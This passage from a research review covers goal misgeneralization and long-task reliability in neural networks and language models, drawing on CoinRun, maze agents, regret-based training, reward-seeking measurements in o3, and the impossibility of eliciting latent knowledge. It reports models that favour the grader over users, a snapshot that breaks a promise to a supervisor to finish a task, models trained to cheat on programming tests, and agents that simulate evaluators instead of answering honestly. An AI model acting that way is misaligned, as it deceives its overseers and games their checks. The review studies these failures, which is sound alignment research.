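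The conversations were equally long, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a pattern of mistakes. Self-conditioning also violates the formula's assumption that errors are independent.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every previous answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns from the conversation also reduced the problem in models without reasoning.

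Sinha and colleagues also gave the models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six words. These were the results for models with reasoning in September 2025:

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
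| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's score would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But numbers can be added in any order, so a model could do much of this task in parallel, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a list of numbers is also within TC⁰, so the formal limits on transformers without written steps do not explain the failure beyond six words.

The number of steps a model can handle also depends heavily on the task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates a limit of 19 to 31 steps for several older models and argues for giving longer work to tools. Its estimate for DeepSeek-R1 on software tasks is 26 steps, whereas the same model could add more than 100 numbers in the tests by Sinha and colleagues. The two studies define the limit differently, but a gap this large suggests that the limit doesn't depend on the model alone.

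*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) found that as mazes grew, models kept making legal moves but stopped completing whole paths. A legal move can still lead into a dead end, so making legal moves doesn't show that the models chose correctly at each junction. When models decided only at junctions and a program handled the rest, navigation improved but still became less reliable in larger mazes.

### ChomskyBench

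*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the classes of problem that Delétang and colleagues had used for small networks. Its benchmark, ChomskyBench, contains 115 tasks written in ordinary language and symbols. For example, the model might have to simulate a simple machine on a string and report the number of steps and the final state. A program checks each answer and marks it correct only if every part is right.

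In April 2026 they published results for 12 models, all since superseded. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of these models each solved. A deterministic context-free task is one that a machine with a stack can do without ever choosing between moves. Unrestricted tasks may need a full Turing machine.

| Task level | o3 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 5.8 |
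| Context-free, deterministic | 20.7 | 6.9 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Context-free, nondeterministic | 28.6 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 21.9 |
| Context-sensitive | 25.0 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.1 |
| Unrestricted | 21.7 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 9.5 |

Of these four models, only Qwen3-235B fits Dong and colleagues' conclusion that performance strictly follows the hierarchy. GPT-5 did worst on deterministic context-free tasks, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on regular tasks, which should be the easiest. The evidence about length is clearer, since accuracy dropped sharply across the tested models as input strings got longer.

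DeepSeek V3.1 solved 12.5% of the tasks on a single attempt, but at least one of 32 attempts was right on 39.1%. Taking the most common of the 32 answers gave only 17.4%, and without a separate checker, a user would not know which attempt to trust. The 39.1% result suggests that the model could sometimes carry out procedures that it usually got wrong, although some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses.

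Dong and colleagues attribute most failures to execution, because the models seemed to understand the terminology better than they applied the rules. The evidence for this distinction is weak, because it comes from ratings by DeepSeek V3.1, which had solved only about one task in eight itself and also rated its own mistakes.

The printed example task is also ambiguous. The machine has two different instructions for reading the letter "a" in the same state, and according to a comment in the checking program, context determines which applies. A computable answer is a reliable ground truth only if the rules in the question are unambiguous.

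### Models in the second half of 2026

More recent work shows that language models may be able to complete long chains of exact steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (September 2026) has a language model work through MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short checksum. The calculation takes 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier results, and the final answer can be checked bit by bit. A model with 99% accuracy per step would complete all 196 calls correctly only about 14% of the time.

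The study makes the arithmetic reliable by repeating basic operations and using the most common answer. If each operation is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the majority answer from three attempts is right about 99.97% of the time. This raises the chance of completing 196 steps correctly from 14% to about 94%. The system's reliability therefore depends on the voting as well as the model.

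Current models still lose accuracy on longer tasks. In October, *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested models that write code to build and run three-dimensional scenes. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 working in the coding tool Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it worked in another coding tool, Codex CLI. A model's apparent reliability on long tasks can thus depend on the software it works in.

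*Openhagen Worlds* (November 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on simulated scientific investigations. The model solved most single questions but only 8 of 14 eight-stage investigations, while a scripted reference program solved 13. If stages were independent, a success rate of about 93% per stage would be enough to produce the model's score, so the result does not imply that it used a different method in long investigations. The estimate is also rough because there were only 14 investigations.

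When GPT-6.1 Sol had a Python tool and information about what kinds of model could explain the data, it ran the same exhaustive search as the reference program. It chose and coded a suitable algorithm, but the computer carried out the search, so a correct result on a larger problem is weak evidence of whether the language model could have carried out the steps itself.

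## Reinforcement-learning agents that learned the wrong goal

The networks in earlier sections learned mostly from correct answers, but a reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward, without being told which feature of the situation earned it. To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers look for situations that require different actions for two goals, when pursuing either one earned the same reward in training.

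### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This happened consistently across ten seeds.

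The agents that missed the coins still reached the end of unfamiliar levels, so they were clearly competent. They might have learned to go right, or they might have learned to head for the wall, because the coin had always been next to it. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could walk through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

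The network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training. These estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, so the network had no single learned goal that a better test could have revealed.

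When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and more variety helped further. Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin touched it somewhat more often than that, so the coin probably had some influence on them.

### Mazes, colours and keys

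In a second game, the agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and made the region larger from one experiment to the next. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. Improvement was much slower than in CoinRun, perhaps because heading for the corner still brings the agent close to cheese that is near it, whereas a coin in the middle of a level can be far from the end.

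Another version of the maze had no favoured position. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Reach yellow things" and "reach diagonal lines" had earned the same reward in training, so either choice could be a mistake only relative to what the designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues conceded the same difficulty for pictures of stars and moons.

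In a third game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening a chest earns reward, and each chest uses up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Trying to reach the pictures is stronger evidence than the order of collection that keys themselves attracted the agent, because the pictures could never help it open a chest.

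Langosco and colleagues describe this goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which is looser than "go right". They also proposed a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares the hypothesis that the agent was aiming for some target with the hypothesis that it was following a fixed procedure without one. In a small grid world, where every square could be a candidate target, the test assigned a probability of more than 99.9% to the agent having a goal when its path led reliably to the wrong square, and about 7% when it had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. In larger environments, the calculation soon becomes impractical, and researchers have to choose which candidate goals to include.

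### The definition and a language model

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without those probabilities. A system misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new situation, it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. In their definition, a system is capable of a task if a little further training is enough for it to do the task well, and its behaviour fits a goal if it achieves that goal without further training.

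The definition also covers systems that never receive a reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. In each example, the model asked the user for the values of the two unknowns in an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3, then evaluated it. Gopher went on to handle expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it often asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

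All ten examples fit both the rule "ask for each unknown value" and the rule "always ask something before answering". The number of unknowns corresponds to length in the earlier experiments, except that here the model handled the longer problems and failed on the shortest. It could do the arithmetic, so the extra question was not a failure of capability. But "goal" may not be the right word, because the model could equally be described as copying the format of its examples, and the definition does not distinguish between the two descriptions.

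### A population of maze agents

CoinRun and similar experiments each compare one or two suspected goals with the intended one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead measured which objects agents chose from a large set, and tested whether the agents' training history could predict those choices. The agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in sequence. Some mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. Of the 298 agents, 108 trained without distractors.

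After training, each agent faced every pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Many of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained to reach. Nothing in training required the choices to be consistent, so Brown and Young first checked whether they were. They gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, and assumed that the difference between two scores determines the odds of choosing one object over the other. Under this assumption, an agent that prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1 should prefer A to C by 9 to 1.

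Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The choices therefore followed a fairly stable order, even among unfamiliar objects. Shape usually influenced them more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence of all. Colour had more influence than shape in the maze used by Langosco and colleagues, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature networks rely on.

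Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses had a much stronger preference for blue objects and diamonds than one trained only on red crosses. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent was more attracted to that feature, and less attracted to the second object's new feature, than it would have been without the first stage.

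Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on an object raises this sum until it reaches a fixed target, and each feature receives a share of the increase in proportion to its salience. The model's fitted saliences are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, and the target is 1.43. If all values start at zero and training on one feature has no effect on others, the calculation gives:

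| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

In the third row, red already has a value of 0.48 when the second stage begins, so the red diamond's value needs to rise by only 0.95 instead of 1.43. The diamond shape therefore gains less value than it would in a fresh agent. The cross keeps its full value because the second stage contains no crosses. This agent would still value a red cross at 1.97 and a red diamond at 1.43, although it trained most recently on red diamonds.

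The full model also includes effects of one feature on another. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents and predicts their choices from the training history alone. It reaches 79% on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is the best possible fit with a separate score for every agent and object. A version that considers only the last training stage reaches 59%, so the earlier stage matters. A version that includes both stages but ignores their order reaches 78%. Order can make a large difference when two objects share a feature, as the table shows, but it explains little of the overall variation.

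All of this evidence, including the scores, comes from the agents' choices, and a network could make those choices without containing anything that corresponds to a value for "red". Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how much two agents with the same history would differ. In the bracket population, that difference was sometimes very large. Brown and Young argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this, but we cannot tell from those histories how often training on a given sequence of objects produces a given preference.

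An agent's apparent goal can also change within a single stage of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows a maze agent trained with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at random places in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. Stopping training in the middle phase would have produced an agent that still headed for the corner, even though most training episodes placed the cheese at random.

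### When training rules out the wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out how much variety would be enough for two idealized ways of training. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can lose more than some amount *C* of the true reward there. In all other levels, pursuing the wrong goal perfectly also earns the full reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, with the total reward in each level scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

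Ordinary training maximizes average reward over the training levels, but in practice only to within some distance ε of the maximum. Their first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, some agent meets this standard but perfectly pursues the wrong goal after deployment, where its average reward falls short of the best possible by more than β*C*. The proof is that an agent always pursuing the wrong goal loses no reward in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2% of the maximum, such an agent meets the standard. With β at 0.9 and *C* at 0.5, it would lose more than 0.45 on average after deployment.

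The alternative is to minimize regret, which is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent obtains. A second program, the adversary, chooses the mixture of levels that maximizes the agent's expected regret, and training minimizes this worst case. By the second theorem, any agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum obtains a true reward within ε of the highest possible after deployment, whatever the mixture of levels.

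The proof uses the fact that the agent can see which level it is in. In principle, one agent could therefore act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. An agent that pursues the wrong goal fails this condition if its regret in any level exceeds ε, because the adversary would choose that level every time.

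The guarantee holds only if the levels that occur after deployment are available for training, at least to the adversary, and the reward is correct in them. The first theorem shows that ordinary training can accept a wrong goal, but it doesn't establish whether training will find one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three grid worlds: one where cheese is usually in a corner, one where cheese is usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced agents with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so the share needed depends on the task.

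The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them repeatedly. In the corner task, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The strongest version also made small edits to levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It remained robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

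Nobody can calculate the best possible reward in most real tasks, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level. This estimate worked poorly in the key task. When chests are scarce, the agent rarely earns a high reward by chance, so the estimate is too low and the agent's regret looks small. The adversary therefore neglected these levels, which were the ones that mattered, and the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

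The experimenters built the wrong goals into these tasks, so they could measure how much reward each agent earned under both the wrong goal and the right one. A low score on levels that distinguish the two goals, together with a high score under the wrong goal, is good evidence of what an agent had learned. Intermediate agents were harder to describe. In one comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls of a maze fixed and moved the cheese between squares. With better training, agents reached the cheese on a growing share of the squares, so some were pursuing it in one part of the maze and ignoring it in another.

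### Models that follow the grader

A more general wrong goal would be to pursue whatever the training process rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) called this reward-seeking and looked for it in language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Much of these models' reinforcement learning uses a grader, an automated process that scores their outputs. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want behaves identically to one that does what it expects the grader to reward.

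The remedy of Abdel Sadek and colleagues works against the goal of reaching a maze's corner, but not against the goal of seeking reward. If the reward is correct in every training level, a reward-seeking agent earns full reward in all of them, so an adversary can't find a level where the agent has regret. The agent would behave differently from one with the intended goal only where its behaviour is not graded or is graded wrongly.

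Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and kept the tasks the same. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python code and users preferred an explicit loop. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. Neither set showed a model acting on these preferences. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

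grader gap = (share of compact lists when the grader prefers them) − (share of compact lists when users prefer them).

If a model wrote compact lists 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap would be 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that followed users would have a negative gap.

Teaching only one preference at a time did not work in early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required compact lists, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and wrote compact lists. Setting two parties against each other rules out the possibility that the model follows one because it assumes the other agrees.

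To check the method on models with known goals, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original gpt-oss-120b already favouring the grader. This explanation is plausible, but the check only partly succeeded. A second check used models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Averaged over three opposing parties, the grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

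The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's model o3, taken at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In later snapshots, the gap between the grader and every other party was larger on average. The gaps among the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later snapshots simply responded more strongly to everything in the documents.

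Højmark and colleagues then made honesty conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke it.

| What the documents claimed | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
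| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | 24% | 9% |

The late snapshot followed the grader in both rows, whereas a model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Before it read any documents, the late snapshot already broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so the first set of documents hardly changed its behaviour. The second set made it far more honest.

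This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what the late snapshot did, but it does not show why. A model might value a high grade for its own sake or seek one to protect some other goal from further training, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish the two. The invented documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. In one printed transcript, the late snapshot recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's, and easier recall of facts about graders could by itself produce a gap. The researchers examined several such explanations, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the rise. All the snapshots came from one training run, so it is uncertain how common the trend is.

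### How unrewarded traits spread

A trait can become more common in training even though the reward never depends on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If each possible output keeps its traits and training changes only how often the model produces it, then

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative growth,

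where relative growth is an output's new probability divided by its old one. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct. The grader is mentioned in 60% of the correct outputs and 40% of the incorrect ones, so in 50% of all outputs. If training raises the share of correct outputs to 90% without changing those two rates, mentions appear in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of outputs. Mentions rise by 8 points even though the reward depends only on correctness, because they are more common among correct outputs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* finds the same pattern in a small simulated policy, where traits that correlate positively with reward increase and traits that correlate negatively with it decrease.

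In this example, this kind of selection stops once all outputs are correct, because they all earn the same reward and training no longer favours those that mention the grader. Similarly, agents that collect every coin in training earn the same reward whether they learned "go right" or "get the coin", so reward alone can't favour either goal. The preference for one must come from inductive bias or from earlier in training, when some agents' habits earned more reward than others.

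Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to measure these pressures in real training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait researchers have already chosen to measure more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research reports checking it on several training set-ups and models. The framework cannot by itself identify a model's goal, because one trait, such as mentioning the grader, can accompany several goals.

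It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. In a varied set of tasks, a model with a separate habit for each task must learn many habits, while a reward-seeker can use the same approach throughout. This complicates the lesson of CoinRun, because moving the coin makes "go right" a poor strategy, but "do whatever earns the reward" works as well as before. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, gives a similar result: even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, it dominates by the end of training if the environments are varied enough.

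The o3 results are compatible with this prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues followed a single run and did not vary how diverse its tasks were. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of one model with the same compute on narrower and broader sets of tasks, then compare their grader gaps.

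## From algorithms to goals: the argument and the case for testbeds

Højmark and colleagues had to infer what o3 was pursuing from its reactions to invented documents, because nobody has an independent record of its goal. Parity and sorting have computable answers, which makes algorithmic tasks attractive for studying how training selects one of several possible goals. The argument for using them has four steps:

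1. Training data often fit more than one rule.
2. Inductive bias, the seed and the mix of training examples then determine which rule a network learns.
3. Reward leaves goals open in the same way, because agents with different goals can earn the same reward.
4. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence about a system's goal.

### How well each step holds

More than one rule fits any finite training set, but this matters only if training has a real chance of producing a wrong one. Li and colleagues showed that this can happen. Their bracket networks mastered the same kind of data but followed different rules on strings left out of it.

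A wrong rule may even win when the data count against it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make this case with the local learning coefficient, the measure of simplicity that Wang and Murfet used. Suppose a simple, wrong solution has a slightly higher loss than the intended one. In Bayesian statistics, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the wrong solution after *n* examples is roughly

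*d* ln *n* − *gn*,

where *d* is how much lower its coefficient is and *g* is how much higher its loss is per example. The advantage of simplicity grows ever more slowly, while the penalty for the higher loss grows steadily. If *d* is 10 and *g* is 0.001, the wrong solution stays ahead until about 117,000 examples. A developer could therefore specify the goal perfectly and still get a simplified version of it by stopping too early.

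Gradient descent need not follow Bayesian odds, but it seemed to in an experiment described by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. Transformers first approached a simple solution that generalized, then settled on a more complex one that memorized the training data. A preference for simplicity can therefore work for the intended solution as well as against it.

The second step is well supported for small networks, although the relative importance of the three influences varies. In Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, slightly larger starting weights in one layer were enough to determine which sorting solution the networks learned. On the bracket data, LSTMs tended to learn the nesting rule whatever the seed.

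CoinRun and the maze agents support the step from rules to goals. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* adds a theoretical link by extending the mathematics of the learning coefficient to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. In a small grid world, regret fell in sudden steps while the coefficient rose. Wang and Murfet infer that Bayesian odds could favour "go to the corner" over "go to the cheese" even if it earns less reward.

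In reinforcement learning, unlike in the algorithmic experiments, an agent's actions influence the data it learns from, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out. This could make wrong goals harder to correct. A network learning addition receives the same sums whatever rule it is using, but an agent that always runs right has little experience of turning back, so an early habit can keep it from finding the evidence that would change the habit.

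If two goals lead to identical behaviour in training, observing that behaviour does not change the odds between them. It rules out only goals that would have done badly. The odds between the remaining goals depend on how often this kind of training produces each one. We can estimate such odds for one sorting task, where 26 of 100 networks trained in the same way used both layers. No comparable figure exists for the goals of large language models. The argument supports uncertainty about a system's goal, but by itself it gives no reason to think the goal is probably wrong.

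### Path dependence

In alignment research, path dependence means how sensitive a model's final behaviour is to the details of its training. It matters for inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its developers trained it on, because it affects how they could predict which goal the system adopts.

If path dependence is low, different training runs produce similar models. Researchers could then predict the final model from a general tendency of training, such as a preference for simple solutions, without following the training step by step. If path dependence is high, they need to know what the network learned early, since early features can support later ones or make them unnecessary.

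High path dependence would make some safety work easier. An early goal would tend to persist, so a test halfway through training would be informative and an early correction would be more likely to last. However, two companies could train models in nearly the same way and get different goals, so good results for one model would offer little reassurance about the other. With low path dependence, results would carry over better between companies, but later training could undo an early correction.

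The term covers both how much results vary between runs and how long early features persist within a run, and these need not go together. In the bracket experiments, changing the seed often changed the rule a network learned, yet many one-layer networks seemed to drop the first-symbol rule during training. So a network's early behaviour can be a poor predictor of its final rule, even when different runs end with different rules.

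Early goals did persist in Brown and Young's maze agents. A geometric reading of their model explains why. Each stage of training projects the agent's hidden values onto the nearest point where the current goal is valuable enough, so the second stage doesn't push the agent to unlearn an unrelated goal from the first.

These results suggest that path dependence varies with the task and the training method, so developers may be able to choose methods with more or less of it. Low path dependence is difficult to demonstrate because researchers would have to establish that models from many runs agree on practically every input, whereas two runs that end differently are enough to show that training details matter. Agreement is easier to check on an algorithmic task, because researchers can compute where the candidate rules disagree and test the models on those inputs.

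### Where the analogy is weak

Most networks that fail on longer inputs lose competence, so their failures are limited evidence about goals. A transformer that guesses the parity of a long string, unlike the CoinRun agent, is not successfully pursuing another aim. The bracket networks are more like the CoinRun agent, since many of them consistently followed a rule other than the intended one, on strings of familiar length. Ambiguous training data is more useful than longer test inputs for studying goals.

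A parity network follows a rule, but it probably doesn't have an objective. One sign of an objective is that a system reaches the same result by different means when circumstances change. A maze agent can take a new route around a new wall, but a parity network has only one correct output for each string and no other way to bring about a result.

Some philosophers would not require a goal to be a distinct thing inside the system. Li and colleagues take an instrumentalist view of their own explanations, judging a concept by how well it predicts observations. By that standard, we can justifiably say that Brown and Young's agents have goals, because a ranking of objects predicted most of the agents' choices. Saying that a parity network "wants" the right answer adds no predictions to those we can make from the rule alone.

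Testers of length generalization also have an obvious way to change the inputs, which is to vary their length, but testers of goals have no such guide. If 20 features of an environment never varied in training, a tester could choose one feature to change in 20 ways, two in 190 ways, and any number of them in more than a million ways. In CoinRun, moving the coin was not enough to tell "go right" from "go to the wall".

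This difference is smaller than it seems. In parity, the number of ones mattered more than the length of the string, and in sorting, the gaps between numbers mattered. Researchers had to work out which direction to test even though these tasks have complete rules and computable answers, and doing so for goals is likely to be harder.

Pretraining may be the most important difference between today's language models and small networks trained from random weights. The language models' pretraining text contains a great deal about what people want, so they may already represent the intended goal before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning would then only have to connect that representation to the model's behaviour. A small network starts without the representation, so it is a poor model of this process.

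But the same text also describes tests, graders and rewards, so pretraining may supply the wrong goals as well as the right one. The experiments with o3 presumably worked because the model had already learned something about what graders and users are. Pretraining probably changes how likely a model is to learn each goal, but we cannot predict which goal its behaviour will follow just from knowing that it can represent the intended one.

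### Correct feedback can leave the goal open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the argument applied to honesty. Eliciting latent knowledge means training an AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. The developers can reward true answers only where they can check them, so they have to hope the system will also be honest elsewhere.

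In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether programs are correct. A human engineer labels the training programs and makes no mistakes. Both "say whether the program is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn full reward. The two policies differ on a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues call such a case goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution available for training. An ambiguous training set is the equivalent for algorithms. In their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, an agent must be optimal in training, but on new distributions it must be optimal for a different objective and perform very badly on the intended one.

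Their key lemma assumes that a training strategy may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. Some of those agents follow the intended objective in training and the other objective elsewhere, so the strategy may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. In the case of honesty, the agent may learn to simulate the evaluator even if the evaluator is always right in training, provided that the evaluator is wrong somewhere else.

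The result is worse if the evaluator also makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict. An honest agent would lose reward whenever the evaluator was wrong, so every agent that earns the highest possible reward must simulate the evaluator.

The lemma depends on the assumption that training does not favor any agent over another that performs equally well. Real training does favor some agents, as the difference between LSTMs and transformers on brackets shows. The conclusion that a strategy "may" produce a dishonest agent is also true whether the chance is one in a million or close to certain. The theorem shows that, under this assumption, correct feedback cannot guarantee honesty, just as correct labels on short strings cannot rule out a table of counts. Estimating the risk requires evidence about which agents training tends to produce.

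The formal definition of misgeneralization also allows almost any objective as the alternative, because any fixed behaviour is optimal for an objective that rewards exactly that behaviour. If a parity network answers "even" whenever a string has more than 20 ones, its behaviour is optimal for the objective of giving those answers. To distinguish a wrong goal from an ordinary error, researchers need to name plausible alternative objectives before they test the system.

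### The case for small, ambiguous tasks

Exact mathematical functions could serve as testbeds for alignment methods. They provide unlimited data, are easy to modify and work with small networks, which take little compute to train. For example, researchers could train one network to apply different functions to different sets of numbers, then compare how it generalizes under several alignment methods.

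A sceptic would reply that success on an algorithmic task is very weak evidence that a method will work on a real alignment problem. Small models lack important features of the problem, including any understanding of what alignment is. A supporter of such testbeds can accept this and still expect to learn from tasks designed to have particular properties.

The objection is convincing if the purpose is to certify an alignment method, but less so if it is to find the method's faults. A method that cannot tell which of two known rules a tiny network follows is unlikely to identify the goal of a large one. Experiments on the bracket networks have already exposed such a problem, because disabling a mechanism had little effect on familiar inputs but large effects on unfamiliar ones. Researchers who study larger models can take that as a warning even if the same mechanism never appears in those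 models.

Li and colleagues aim to predict where a model will fail, much as a manufacturer specifies the conditions under which an instrument is reliable. They expect this to be harder in larger models, where individual attention heads matter less and random variation has a smaller but nonzero effect. Useful internal patterns are also harder to find when nobody knows the ways a model might generalize.

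Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the stronger claim that testing cannot provide enough assurance for widely used, general AI systems, because models with equal scores can work differently inside and behave differently in new situations. They argue that researchers would need to understand how training data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure affects its behaviour.

They consider the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that steam engines also began with practical tinkering, but accidents at higher pressures and temperatures made a theory of heat necessary. The comparison gives a reason to want a theory but does not show that small tasks will provide one. Wang and Murfet, who changed which bracket rule networks learned, describe their method's uses for alignment as prospective.

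### What a testbed for objectives needs

A useful testbed has to make it possible to be wrong about a network's objective and to find out. This requires:

- **A computable ground truth.** For every test input, a program can work out the best action under the intended objective.
- **At least two named objectives.** Each earns full reward in training, and the researchers write them down before testing.
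- **Inputs that separate the objectives.** The test also includes equally unfamiliar inputs on which the objectives agree, so that researchers can check whether the network is still competent.
- **Many seeds.** Otherwise, nobody can tell a common result from an accident.
- **Predictions made before the test.** Someone who sees the behaviour first can almost always find an objective that fits it.

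Brown and Young's mazes come closest for learned goals, partly because the researchers tested predictions across different kinds of training. A model fitted only to agents trained in one stage predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A model fitted to agents trained without distractors also worked for agents trained with them.

The main limitation is that each training history was run with only one seed. All the agents also used the same type of network and the same training algorithm. The predictions came from the agents' training histories, so they do not show whether someone could identify a goal by examining the network itself.

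### Planning networks

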